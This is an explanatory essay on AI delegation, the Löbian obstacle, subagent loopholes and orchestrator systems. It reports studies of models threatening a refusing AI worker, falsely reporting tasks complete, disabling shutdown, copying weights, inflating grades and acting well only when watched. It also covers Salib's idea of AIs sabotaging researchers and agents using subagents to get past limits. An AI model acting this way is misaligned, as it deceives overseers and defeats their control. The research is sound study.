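The restriction therefore didn't reduce overall accuracy in this test, but the test suited the design because Tzanis and Klontzas left out values that require outside knowledge, which a menu-based agent often can't supply. The language models were all small enough to run on one graphics card, so the comparison doesn't cover the most capable ones.

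Another comparison is hard to interpret. When a request omitted a required value, the menu-based agents were scored as correct in 86.2 to 93.7 per cent of cases, and the language models in at most 5.7 per cent. But the scoring required a call with the missing value left blank, so a language model that asked "Which file do you mean?" would have failed. The most accurate language model invented the missing value in 27.6 per cent of these cases, which is clearer evidence against the language models.

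The menu-based agents were somewhat less able to interpret what people write. On a database of clinical trials, where requests contain many identifiers, they filled in 82.9 per cent of the stated values correctly on average, compared with 95.4 per cent for the language models when reasoning. They also had trouble recognising when a function did the right task but couldn't handle the given type of input. They declined only 57.3 per cent of such requests, though the language models did slightly worse.

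On the same hardware and software, the same input always gives the same output, so someone can replay a run exactly and inspect each choice. But the bound applies only to the contents of a call, not its consequences. An agent that never invents a folder name will still process the wrong patients' scans if a user names the wrong folder.

### The 2012 prediction and the products of 2026

Karnofsky was largely right about how engineers could divide up an AI system, because the loop that turns a language model into an agent is software separate from the model. The first widely used chatbots were also closer to tools than to agents.

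Karnofsky was wrong to expect that most developers would stop at tools. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year, and Microsoft built its 2025 developer conference around agents. By July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents at once on a single benchmark. Gwern, arguing from economics, predicted this better. Yudkowsky had also noted in 2012 that most software already acted without asking, such as the software that adjusts a car's fuel mixture. This doesn't refute Karnofsky's claim that tools would be safer, because customers may choose a more useful system even if it is more dangerous.

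Some products compromise by having an agent ask for approval before certain actions. This lets people see what the agent will do before it acts, as Karnofsky wanted, but only if they read the requests. Gwern expected users to check a system's answers less as they came to trust it, and someone approving the fiftieth command of the day probably reads it less carefully than the first.

*Aren't AIs just tools?* also argues that engineers can't make an AI a docile tool just by wanting one, because training an AI to be effective tends to make it behave more like an agent. It mentions OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of a test environment to fix a broken test. That is a good reason not to rely on training alone to keep a system within its task. It is a weaker objection to bounds in the surrounding software, since o1 could break out only because it could run commands.

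### What a bound lets people predict

If the software enforces a bound, people can predict some of a system's behaviour without knowing its goal or how capable it is. The route planner will display a list and won't buy a ticket, even during a strike its designers never considered. The bound also limits the damage the planner can do directly. It is much less help in predicting which route will come first, whether the advice will be good, or whether the traveller will reach Lisbon on time.

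It also doesn't settle what happens when many people follow the advice. Gwern cites navigation apps, which Los Angeles residents and others have accused of making traffic worse. Braess's paradox, a standard example from traffic theory, shows how this can happen even when every recommendation is correct.

Suppose 4,000 drivers go to work by one of two routes. One crosses a narrow bridge and then follows a motorway. The other follows a different motorway and then goes through a narrow tunnel. Each motorway takes 45 minutes, and the bridge and the tunnel each take $n/100$ minutes when $n$ drivers use them. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes

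$$\frac{2000}{100} + 45 = 65 \text{ minutes}$$

A navigation app then discovers a very short side street from the end of the bridge to the start of the tunnel. The first driver to use it crosses both the bridge and the tunnel and arrives in about 40 minutes, so the app recommends it to everyone. Once all 4,000 drivers follow the advice, each trip takes

$$\frac{4000}{100} + \frac{4000}{100} = 80 \text{ minutes}$$

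The app still recommends the side street, which is correct because any driver who went back to an old route would take 85 minutes. Although the app has only displayed routes, everyone now gets to work 15 minutes later than before.

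## Why an agent might build subordinates it can control

A bounded tool, such as a navigation app, leaves the action to its user, and that user can be an AI agent. An agent can also direct other agents or build new ones. It then faces the choice that Karnofsky and his critics argued about, whether to give a helper the freedom to act or keep the helper limited and do more of the work itself.

### What an agent gains by delegating

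Suppose a strike closes Lisbon airport, and a travel company's agent has to rebook 600 passengers. At two minutes each, the job takes 20 hours, and most of the alternative seats will be gone by then. Sixty subordinates working in parallel could finish in 20 minutes, provided they don't compete for the same seats. Some subordinates may also do parts of the job better than the agent. A small, fast model can watch for timetable changes, and a model specialized in each airline's refund rules can handle the claims.

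The agent saves little time if it checks every booking itself, so it has to leave some unchecked. But a subordinate might choose whichever seats are quickest to book, put parents and children on different flights, and report 600 successes. The agent then has the same problem with its subordinates that the company has with the agent.

Researchers who study the theory of agents call this problem robust delegation. An agent wants to hand work to another system, possibly a more capable one, and needs good reason to expect that the system will serve the agent's goal. The agent may be unable to write down that goal in full, and so unable to copy it into the new system. A helper is also most useful where it knows things its builder doesn't, which is where the builder is least able to judge its decisions. Kings choosing heirs and founders writing a charity's charter have faced similar problems.

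### A delegation calculation

Suppose an agent has three options, each scored by how well it serves the agent's goal. Doing the job alone scores 10. Building a successor, a more capable system that takes over the work, scores 30 if the successor shares the agent's goal and −50 if it doesn't, because it has enough ability and access to do serious damage. Building a limited subordinate scores 18 if the agent can keep it under control and −5 if not.

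If the successor shares the goal with probability 0.7, and the subordinate stays controllable with probability 0.9, the expected values are

$$0.7 \times 30 - 0.3 \times 50 = 6 \quad \text{(successor)}$$

$$0.9 \times 18 - 0.1 \times 5 = 15.7 \quad \text{(subordinate)}$$

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the worst option can have the best possible outcome. The agent would do better alone, even though the successor will probably share its goal.

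The choice depends heavily on how well the agent can pass on its goal. If the successor shares it with probability $p$, its expected value is

$$30p - 50(1 - p) = 80p - 50$$

This exceeds 10 when $p$ is above 0.75, and 15.7 when $p$ is above about 0.82. If $p$ stays at 0.7, the successor also becomes the best option if the loss from a bad one is less than about 17.7, or if a good one is worth more than about 43.9.

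Less reliable control over the subordinate can instead make it better for the agent to do the job alone. If the agent keeps control with probability $q$, the subordinate is worth $23q - 5$, which is less than the 10 from working alone when $q$ is below about 0.65. The successor is still worth only 6, so less reliable control over subordinates doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to build something more powerful.

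Competition can provide that reason. Suppose a rival company's agent builds a capable successor that takes most of the remaining seats. Working alone is now worth 2 and a controlled subordinate 5, so the subordinate's expected value drops to $0.9 \times 5 - 0.1 \times 5 = 4$. If the agent's own successor can still compete, building it is now the best option at 6, although it is no safer than before.

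### Would an AI avoid improving itself?

Many writers on AI risk expect an AI that can improve itself to do so, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, takes this view and adds that an AI would correct whatever it considered a flaw by its current standards. For example, an AI that had picked up something like human curiosity might replace it with a more efficient calculation of what information is worth.

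The law professor Peter Salib argues for nearly the opposite conclusion from similar premises. People fear a more capable AI because it could have almost any goal, would probably seek resources and protect itself whatever its goal was, and would be hard to align with its makers. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, points out that an AI about to build a more capable system has the same reasons for caution. In his example, an AI that makes paper clips builds a stronger one to collect steel, and the steel collector starts dismantling the computers that its builder runs on. (He allows that an AI's "fears" may be a metaphor. The argument needs only a system that acts as if it had them.)

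To avoid conflict with a new system, an AI could try to give it the same goal by copying its own objective function, the formula that scored its behaviour in training. But if that formula counts only the paper clips each system makes itself, the new system would be a stronger competitor for the same steel. Sharing one formula and one running score would remove the competition. Even then, the new system might end up with a different goal, because training doesn't always instil the goal that the formula rewards.

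Salib describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys. Only the chests earned a reward, but there were always more chests than keys, so picking up every key helped the AI earn more. When the researchers put it in a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. In the same way, training might lead the paper-clip AI to value bending metal, and lead its successor to value casting metal, which makes clips faster. The successor would be an improvement by the original formula but a disaster for the first AI's actual goal. The first AI can't easily copy its actual goal into the successor, because the goal is spread over billions of numbers that neither people nor the AI can interpret.

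How an AI responds to this depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and aligning the systems it builds. Salib expects recognition to come first and alignment last, because most people can understand the danger, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI that had the first two abilities but not the third would know how to improve itself but would hold off because it could not align the result. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, to the extent that AIs can influence it.

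If alignment turned out to be easier than self-improvement, an AI wouldn't need to wait before improving itself. Salib finds this possibility reassuring, because people can already improve AI and so would probably solve alignment soon. But an AI only has to pass on its own goal, and a method that preserved a simple goal, such as filling one file with ones, might be useless for preserving what people care about. If so, fear of a misaligned successor would restrain AIs with complicated, humane goals more than AIs with simple ones.

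A weakness of this objection is that a simply stated goal may be no easier to train into a system than a complex one. "Open chests" is about as simple as a goal can be, and training still produced an AI that gathered useless keys. Simplicity would help much more if an AI could write its successor's goal directly into code.

An AI could improve itself without new training by running the same program on faster processors or making exact copies of itself. Salib accepts that better hardware carries relatively little risk, but notes that a much faster mind might develop different priorities, and that building a chip factory would attract attention. He objects to copies because an AI's goal may refer to the AI itself. If its goal is to maximise the metal that it bends itself, each copy will aim to maximise its own bending rather than the original's.

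Neither objection seems strong enough to rule out modest steps. Moving to a processor that is 10 per cent faster probably won't change an AI's priorities, and the AI can move back if something goes wrong. It can also make copies that delete themselves after one task and can't copy themselves. Each of these steps is more like the limited subordinate in the delegation calculation than like the successor, and an AI could become considerably more powerful by accumulating them. So Salib's argument gives an AI a reason to prefer some ways of gaining ability to others, but only a weak reason to refuse them all.

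Competition can also put pressure on an agent. Salib thinks AIs might escape an arms race more easily than people can, because they could show one another their code, copies could infer one another's plans, and there would be few AIs at first. He concedes that showing code helps only if other AIs can understand it. Joshua Gans had earlier used economic models to reach a similar conclusion about self-improvement, but he assumed that an AI couldn't solve alignment and could improve itself only by building narrower systems specialised in gaining power.

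An AI might also build a better AI because people told it to. An agent that follows instructions would train its replacement if a company asked, whether or not doing so served its own interests. Recognising a risk is also evidently not enough to make a capable agent stop, since many of the people building advanced AI say that it could be extremely dangerous and build it anyway.

### The Löbian obstacle

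An agent wouldn't have to estimate how reliable its successor is if it could prove that everything the successor concluded was true, but a result in mathematical logic limits what the agent can prove. The mathematician Nik Weaver illustrates the problem by describing a machine M that reasons in a formal system S, a fixed set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. M may take a certain action only after proving a statement A, such as "this timetable has no missed connections".

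In the simplest case given by Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, M builds an assistant that reasons in the same system, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. M now knows that S proves A, but it needs A itself before it can act. The missing step is

$$\text{if } S \text{ proves } A, \text{ then } A$$

To trust everything its assistant might prove, M needs this step for every statement A. M already relies on S, but Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, implies that S can prove the step for a particular statement only if it can prove the statement itself. If S could prove the step for every statement, it would prove every statement, true or false.

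*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) gives the proof line by line. In plainer terms, the proof starts from the assumption that S proves "if S proves A, then A" for some statement A.

1. Formal systems of this strength can express sentences about themselves. So there is a sentence L that amounts to "If S proves L, then A."
2. If S proved L, it would also prove "S proves L", because a system like this can confirm its own proofs. Combining that with what L says, it would prove A. S can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves "if S proves L, then S proves A".
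3. By assumption, S proves "if S proves A, then A". Joining this to step 2, it proves "if S proves L, then A".
4. That is exactly what L says, so S has proved L.
5. S can confirm that proof, so it proves "S proves L".
6. From steps 3 and 5, S proves A.

The argument works for any statement A. If A is "0 = 1", a system that trusts all its own proofs can prove that 0 = 1, and from that it can prove anything, including that a timetable with ten missed connections has none.

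M can still ask for its assistant's proof and check every line. Sometimes this takes little work. If the assistant claims that 8,051 isn't a prime number, it can supply the factors 83 and 97, and M can confirm the claim with one multiplication. Other proofs may be too long for M to check, and M gains nothing from an assistant if it has to repeat all the work.

Weaver notes that a small change in M's rules deals with the simplest case. Its programmers can let M act when it knows that S proves A, just as it would if it had proved A itself, so M never has to draw the forbidden conclusion. This isn't enough in some cases. For instance, M might know that S can prove a statement for each whole number separately, but be unable to prove that the statement holds for all of them.

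To cover those cases, he adds a notion of assertibility, which roughly means having a perfect justification. His extended system proves that each of its own theorems is assertible. It avoids Löb's theorem because it doesn't include the rule "if a statement is assertible, then it is true". M may act on an assertible statement as it would on a proved one. If the axioms of the original system are true, the extended system never proves a false statement of arithmetic, and never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible.

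### An assistant that proves but doesn't act

The problem becomes harder if the second machine acts for itself. M then has to approve in advance every judgement the other machine might make, including ones M can't foresee. One solution Weaver offers is to forbid the second machine to act and use it only as a theorem prover. In the travel company, a subordinate could search for a timetable and prove that it gets all 600 passengers home without a missed connection, and the agent would then buy the tickets. For an AI that rewrites its own code, the equivalent is a limit on which parts it may rewrite.

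This is close to Karnofsky's tool, except that the user is an AI instead of a human. The proof still covers only the written conditions, so the timetable may put a six-year-old on a flight without her parents. But the agent has a chance to notice before it pays.

Weaver also gives a construction in which every machine in an endless chain may act. Each must meet a standard with one fewer layer of assertibility than its builder's. If the first machine started with an ordinary number of layers, such as five, the sixth would have none and couldn't approve a seventh. Weaver avoids this by counting the layers with an infinite series of symbols that have no definite values, each defined as one more than the next. He calls the system nonstandard and doubts that the problem has a standard solution as currently posed. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, whose 2013 paper raised the problem, had found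 two other constructions, which Weaver considered clever but similarly nonstandard.

### Trust based on evidence

People rarely demand this kind of proof. An accountant trusts a spreadsheet program because it has given the right totals before, and a manager trusts a new employee after references and a trial period. An agent built on a language model doesn't derive its actions from axioms either. It can conclude after a thousand successful bookings that a subordinate is probably reliable, even though Löb's theorem prevents a consistent formal system from proving that all its own proofs are sound.

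Ahrenbach tries to weaken the assumptions of the logic. The standard logics of knowledge and belief assume or imply that an agent who believes a statement also believes that it believes the statement. He shows that these logics become contradictory once agents can consider sentences about themselves. In his first replacement, an agent believes a statement only if it seems possible to the agent that it knows the statement, and it needn't be certain about its own beliefs. This removes the contradiction but doesn't help an agent judge another system, because the logic doesn't represent successors or tests of them.

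Tests can change the result of the delegation calculation. Suppose the agent can test a successor before handing over the work. Every successor that shares its goal passes, and 80 per cent of the others fail. When one fails, the agent uses the limited subordinate instead, which is worth 15.7. If the test costs nothing, the expected value of this plan is

$$0.7 \times 30 + 0.3 \times 0.8 \times 15.7 - 0.3 \times 0.2 \times 50 \approx 21.8$$

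That is better than the subordinate alone. Even with a test that caught only half of the bad successors, the expected value would be about 15.9, which is just high enough.

The 80 per cent figure is the least reliable part of the calculation. If the agent measured it on successors that made no attempt to hide their goals, it may not apply to one that recognises the test and behaves well until it is over. If every successor did this, the test would be worthless and the expected value would drop back to 6. Limited subordinates are easier to test, because they have fewer ways to respond and less to gain from waiting.

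Agents can also trust too easily. Suppose an agent needs to book a flight, but every morning it concludes that it can safely wait because its future self will book it tomorrow. The agent never books the flight. Logicians who study self-trusting agents call this the procrastination paradox. The agent avoids Löb's theorem by trusting its future self without a good reason.

### Transparent and interruptible helpers

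A builder that can't be sure of a helper's goals can give it a narrow task, watch what it does and keep the power to stop it. Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 essay *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* helps explain why an agent might prefer such helpers whatever its final goal is. In its example, a cook who cares only about baking a chocolate cake has milk, eggs and flour but no cocoa powder. Getting cocoa becomes an instrumental goal, which matters only as far as it helps with the cake.

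A goal like this has unstated limits. The cook won't trade the eggs for cocoa, because the cake needs both, and will stop looking for cocoa if a bar of chocolate turns up in the cupboard. A helper sent out for cocoa should ideally behave the same way. It should leave the eggs alone, tell the cook what it is doing so that their plans don't clash, and come home if the cook finds the chocolate.

Likewise, a subordinate that looks for hotel rooms for stranded passengers shouldn't spend the money the agent needs for flights, and it should stop when the airport reopens. If it somehow acquired a lasting goal of filling hotel rooms, it might keep booking and treat the agent's cancellations as obstacles. The agent has good reason not to build such a subordinate, whether its own goal is to please passengers or to earn commission.

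A managed agent works within a limited area, and its manager can inspect, change or stop it without effective resistance, while an unmanaged agent pursues its aims without these constraints. Most real arrangements fall in between, and tighter management usually makes a subordinate less useful. A rule that blocks a few bad actions tends to block many good ones too. For example, a subordinate that may book only hotels on an approved list will not find the empty student rooms that a university near the airport is renting out.

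Supervision also slows the work, as it does when a person oversees a trading program. If approving a booking takes half a minute, the agent needs five hours to approve all 600, however many subordinates it has. It could save that time by choosing helpers that are honest and cooperative by disposition and letting them work unsupervised. But it would have to judge their dispositions correctly, which is the difficulty it faced with the successor.

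### Control by the builder and control by people

An agent can have these reasons to build managed subordinates even if its goal doesn't include people's interests. The cook in the essay would protect the eggs and the oven until the cake was done, but wouldn't mind if the oven melted afterward. Similarly, an agent that aims only at high commissions has reason to build subordinates that report to it and stop when it tells them to, but they needn't show their records to the travel company or stop when a passenger objects.

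The delegation calculation has the same limitation. The 0.9 is the probability that the *agent* keeps control of the subordinate, and the payoffs measure success by the agent's goal. If that goal is to earn commission, a subordinate that found passengers the cheapest seats would count as a failure.

Even an AI that refused to build a more powerful system could be out of human control. Salib suggests that cautious AIs might work together to stop people from developing superintelligence, by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code or damaging their hardware. He presents this as a way AIs might save humanity from itself. The AIs would also be deceiving and sabotaging the people responsible for them, partly to avoid being replaced by better models.

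An agent can also use subordinates to get around limits on what it may do. Suppose the traveller limits her booking agent to 100 searches to keep fees down. The agent writes a script that makes 10,000 searches and reports the cheapest fare. The agent has made no searches itself, so it has technically followed her instruction.

In *The subagent problem is really hard*, Armstrong argues that this loophole undermines many proposals for controlling AI. An AI limited to a certain amount of computation can build another without the limit. An AI designed to settle for a good enough result can get it by building one that aims for the best possible result. An AI confined to answering questions could stay confined while arranging for an unconfined copy of itself. Switching off the first AI leaves the others running, and even an AI that wants to shut itself down doesn't necessarily have a reason to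 shut down the systems it has created.

The loophole works best with subordinates that the agent controls well. A script that does exactly what the agent intends is a more dependable way around the traveller's limit than a successor that might develop its own aims. So if developers find that an agent controls its subordinates well, they have learned something about its competence, but not whether it respects the limits they set.

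Developers who wanted to forbid an agent from creating subagents would first have to define a subagent. Armstrong asks whether the term covers a company, an employee, a person the AI has seduced, or a thousand pieces of code that occasionally communicate from different computers. His best attempt defines subagents as intelligences that plan and react to events, but an AI could evade a rule based on that definition by building something that didn't react in the specified way. He sees more promise in limiting an AI's total influence on the world, whether direct or through others, though a faulty measure of influence would also leave gaps.

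A commenter on his essay observed that people have powerful minds but find it very hard to create agents that share their goals, so some AIs might too. Another replied that people would be much better at it if they could copy and modify their own brains. Developers could deny an AI access to its own code, but this adds another safeguard that can fail, and a world with advanced AI will have plenty of other tools for building AI.

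Some limits avoid the problem of definition because they apply to a resource rather than a particular agent. The payment software that stops the traveller's card at €500 counts a script's spending along with the agent's. If ten subordinates each had their own €500 allowance instead, they could spend €5,000 between them.

This arrangement makes shutdown harder. Suppose the traveller switches off her agent on Monday evening, while a subordinate that takes instructions only from the agent is still booking hotels from another server. The agent could have stopped it, but now nobody can. To prevent this, she would need her own way of stopping the subordinate, or an agent whose corrigibility (the property of not resisting correction or shutdown) extended to whatever it built. The subordinate could also be designed to stop whenever it lost contact with the agent, but in the travel company a brief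 network failure would then halt the search for rooms while passengers were still waiting at the airport.

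## How current AI systems direct other AI systems

A present-day agent can create a subordinate with a single function call. *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests language models as orchestrators, describes the call formally. For each subordinate $i$, the orchestrator chooses

$$(r_i,\; m_i,\; \tau_i,\; c_i)$$

where $r_i$ is a written role, $m_i$ the model that will run the subordinate, $\tau_i$ the tools it may use and $c_i$ the context or task it starts with. An agent rebooking stranded passengers might create a "hotel finder" that runs on a small, cheap model, has a hotel search but no payment function, and starts with a list of 40 names. Nobody fixes the set of subordinates before the run begins.

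*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes in detail a working system in which a model trained to direct others acts as the orchestrator. The orchestrator has two functions. The first creates a subordinate from a name and a set of standing instructions, which should define its role, capabilities and boundaries. The second sends a subordinate a task in ordinary language. The orchestrator can launch many subordinates at once, and each sends back a single message when it finishes.

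These functions give the orchestrator little control beyond what it writes. They have no setting for permissions, so a boundary such as "don't open booking sites" is only an instruction, which the subordinate might not follow. Neither function lets the orchestrator stop a subordinate early. Moonshot's engineers set the stopping rule, which is a limit on steps. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the orchestrator could take 15 steps and each subordinate could take 100.

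Moonshot presents the short replies as an advantage, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text and a result is shorter than a full record of the work. But the orchestrator doesn't see how its subordinates got their results.

### Training an orchestrator

Moonshot trained only the orchestrator, using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The subordinates ran on fixed, earlier versions of the model, and training treated their messages as observations, much like search results. Training both together would have made it hard to tell which of them was responsible for a good result, since a final answer can be right despite a subordinate's mistake.

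The reward had three terms:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The last term scores the answer to the whole task. With that term alone, the orchestrator tended to end up doing everything itself, so Moonshot added $r_{\text{parallel}}$, a reward for creating subordinates. But an orchestrator can collect that reward by creating dozens of subordinates with nothing useful to do. The middle term discourages this by rewarding subtasks that subordinates complete. Moonshot reduced the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, so by the end the reward depended only on the answer.

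Moonshot also limited the time a run could take, which it measured in "critical steps". For each stage of a run, it counted the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subordinate. If the orchestrator takes one step to launch three subordinates that need 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 31 critical steps. Splitting the 30-step job equally between two subordinates would reduce the count to 16. If the orchestrator instead added ten subordinates with trivial jobs, the count would still be 31.

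On BrowseComp, the model scored 78.4 per cent with subordinates and 60.6 per cent alone. Much of that gain may come from having more room for context, because a single agent that cleared its history whenever it grew too long scored 74.9 per cent. Unlike Kim and colleagues' study of agent teams, the comparison also didn't hold the amount of work equal. Ten subordinates with 100 steps each can take 1,000 steps between them. The time saving is clearer, as the system reached a given score on another search test 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent.

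The system can use up to 100 subordinates and 1,500 coordinated steps, according to Kimi's announcement. For the next version, K2.6, Moonshot reports up to 300 subordinates and 4,000 steps, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026). The survey found no other company that had publicly disclosed training an orchestrator by reinforcement learning, and it notes that Moonshot omitted details needed to reproduce the training. Other developers' orchestrators may therefore have learned to delegate quite differently.

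### Who decided to create the subordinates

A hierarchy of AI systems can arise because people built it, because a model chose to use functions that people had provided, or because a model set one up without being asked. When people build the hierarchy, its existence is not evidence of what the model would choose.

One of Moonshot's own examples shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model chose to delegate or was following instructions. A user asked K2.5 to make a web page from 32 videos of a computer game, about 24 hours of footage. The model created 32 subordinates, one per video, and told each where to save its analysis. In its written reasoning, the model cited a file of standing instructions that called for parallel subordinates whenever a video was larger than 25 megabytes, so it may have been following that rule. Later it created nine more subordinates to extract short clips.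 It cited no such rule in the published reasoning for that step, so the nine are better evidence that it chose to delegate.

K2.5's readiness to delegate comes partly from its training. Moonshot rewarded the model for creating subordinates and wrote training tasks that were hard for one agent to finish within its limits, although the tasks never told the model to delegate. No part of the published reward favoured subordinates that were easy to inspect or stop.

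Most experiments use hierarchies that people have built, and measure what a model does with the authority it is given. Published cases of agents forming a hierarchy without being asked to are rarer. The clearest example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which agents that were supposed to work alone began assigning jobs to one another.

### When the other agent refuses

Manager Coercion Bench, published by Compassion in Machine Learning in 2026, tests how a model treats an AI worker that won't do its job. The model under test works at a fictional analytics company and needs another AI, Atlas, to do a simple task, such as tidying a data file. Only Atlas can do it, and the company will decommission Atlas if it doesn't. Atlas politely refuses every time. The model can then send Atlas another message, report the task as complete or, in some versions, report that it failed.

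A nine-rung scale measures the pressure in each message, from mild steps such as reframing the request up to threats to Atlas's existence. In the default version, the model assigns a rung to each of its own messages. A report counts as false if it claims the task is complete, because Atlas never does the work.

The researchers tested six models. In every version of the scenario, they ran each model three times on each of ten office tasks, for 30 conversations per model of up to 12 turns each. In the default version, the model is a coordinator of equal standing with Atlas, so Atlas isn't strictly its subordinate.

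The results differed by developer. Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro threatened Atlas's existence in 89 of 120 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 generally did no more than reframe the request, and made one such threat in 60 conversations, during a later repeat of the test. Among the other four, GPT-5.2 went from moderate pressure to threats within four turns, while Grok and Gemini escalated steadily. DeepSeek threatened Atlas in nearly every conversation, but in longer ones it often went back to asking politely.

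The models made threats more often when they were told that they were Atlas's manager. In versions that hid the scale from the models, the four that made threats did so in 45 per cent of conversations as coordinators (109 of 240) and 69 per cent as managers (166 of 240). Gemini was the exception, because it already made threats in most conversations.

Only Grok and Gemini made false reports. When they had no way to report failure, each falsely claimed success in at least 20 of 30 conversations. Removing the scenario's warning that the model would lose the account if the task failed reduced Gemini's false reports to five but left Grok's about the same. When the researchers added an option to report failure, Grok made no false reports in 30 conversations and Gemini made one. The option to report failure did not reduce the threats.

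### Objections to the coercion test

Ozerov, a reader of the study, pointed out that some messages on the top rung could be helpful warnings. One said that Atlas would be decommissioned if it kept refusing, which was true in the scenario. The models also had no way to carry out a threat. Ozerov suggested giving them a tool that deletes Atlas, to see whether they would use it and whether any would do so without warning Atlas first.

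Seeing the scale may have encouraged the models to make threats. As coordinators, the four models threatened Atlas in 74 per cent of conversations when the scale was visible and 45 per cent when it was hidden. The two figures come from different sets of runs, so the gap could have other causes, but a scale that includes threats does draw attention to them.

Some models may also have suspected a test. Only DeepSeek's full reasoning was visible to the researchers. As a manager, it mentioned that it might be in a test in 10 of 30 conversations, and these tended to be ones where it threatened Atlas. As a coordinator it did so in 4 of 30, while its pressure on Atlas stayed near the maximum. That difference is small enough to be chance. The link with threats is awkward for the study, because a model that treats the scenario as a game may threaten a fictional worker more readily than a real one.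 Compassion in Machine Learning accepts that it can't rule this out. (Ozerov adds that future models may have read the paper in training and recognise the scenario.)

Another reason for caution about the split between developers is that Atlas ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, except in a version of the test that used a different model for Grok and Gemini. The two Anthropic models, unlike most of the others, were therefore dealing with refusals written by a model from their own developer. Because Atlas never gives in, the test also can't measure whether threats get work done, and getting work done is what an orchestrator's training would reward.

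### Models that protect other models

An orchestrator can also fail by being too lenient. In *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, Kahn (2026) reports on experiments by Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at two campuses of the University of California. The researchers gave seven models a task that, if done faithfully, would lead to another AI being shut down. In some scenarios, the model graded the other AI's work and had information that a low score meant shutdown. In others, it managed files on a server that was about to close, including the other AI's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

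All seven models sometimes protected another AI, although nothing in the prompts asked them to. They inflated grades, switched off the shutdown mechanism, copied the weights to another server, or behaved properly only when they believed people were watching. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of an AI it had a good working history with in 99.7 per cent of trials. Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights in up to 97 per cent, and in one run it changed a file's date to meet the rule for transfer. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted more openly, refusing to do the task and arguing that the other AI deserved an appeal.

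Potter and colleagues called this "peer preservation". If it occurs in real companies, an orchestrator's reports on its subordinates may be least reliable when people are deciding whether to keep those subordinates running. The team also ran its invented file scenarios in software that companies use to build agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied the weights.

### What a repeat of the experiment found

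*Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, tested five of the models with at least 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and working history. It found the same direction of effect in most scenarios, with models giving more protection to AIs that had been cooperative. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. When the original team reran Gemini 3 Flash with its own unchanged set-up, it also got different results, perhaps because Google had updated the model. The 99.7 per cent figure is therefore a poor forecast of what a company using Gemini 3 Flash would see today.

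The most informative new test replaced the other AI with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. Four models protected the human about as much as they protected the AI, with no significant difference. This is evidence against the idea that AI systems are loyal to each other. The models may instead have learned to be lenient towards anyone facing a severe penalty, or to treat shutdown as a harm.

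Misunderstanding the task doesn't seem to explain the behaviour either. In 99 per cent of the runs where Kimi K2.5 protected the other AI, its written reasoning noted the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification. However, another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, classified this reasoning and also scored the inflated grades and the refusals. The replicators checked only a sample of its scores by hand.

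Other objections concern the scenarios. Google DeepMind researchers had found that earlier cases of models resisting their own shutdown were largely due to prompts that stressed the goal's importance, and nearly disappeared without such language. Song replied that her team's prompts contained no such language. *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For* also reports the criticism that the models may have recognised they were in a simulation, and Potter's reply that the team never claimed the models had a genuine motive to protect their peers.

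### Whether the models have stable preferences

In these studies, models often treated other AI systems differently when details changed that should have little effect on a model with a stable preference about how to treat them. A change of job title raised the rate of threats by 24 percentage points. Allowing more reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect the other AI more often but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 do so less often. The two Claude models in the coercion test were steadier, making almost no threats as either coordinators or managers.

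GPT-5.2 threatened Atlas with shutdown in one study and sometimes protected an AI from shutdown in the other. The model seems to have responded to what each scenario made prominent, which was an unfinished task in the first and a colleague's shutdown in the second. A single preference could also explain both behaviors if the threats were warnings meant to save Atlas, but this seems less likely. Someone who had seen only one of the studies would have predicted the model's behavior in the other poorly.

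Training can also change the form of the behaviour without making it less common. The replicators tested OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, after each of three stages of its training. Its total rate of protective behaviour across the four categories was 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1. The rate of copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8, while the rate of behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A developer that checked only for copied weights would have concluded that training had largely solved the problem.

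None of these experiments let a model choose what kind of subordinate to have. Researchers could run a more direct test with an orchestrator that picks each subordinate's tools, like the one in *SwarmBench*. They could give it a job that it can do alone, with a subordinate that has only a search function, or faster with one that also has a bank card and can create subordinates of its own. They could then vary the deadline, the wording and the job titles, and record which option it chose. If the model consistently chose the limited subordinate, even when that took longer, this would be some evidence that it prefers subordinates it can control.

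## Following a goal and following instructions

An orchestrator that always chose a limited subordinate might be pursuing its own goal, or it might be doing what its instructions implied. Changing the instructions would show which explanation was right.

Suppose a programmer tells an agent to "make the test suite pass". The suite has 200 tests for an online shop, and three fail. Two fail because the shop's code rounds prices wrongly. The third fails because the code uses this year's tax rate and the test still uses last year's. Ten minutes later, the programmer remembers that a colleague is working on the same files, and she types "stop".

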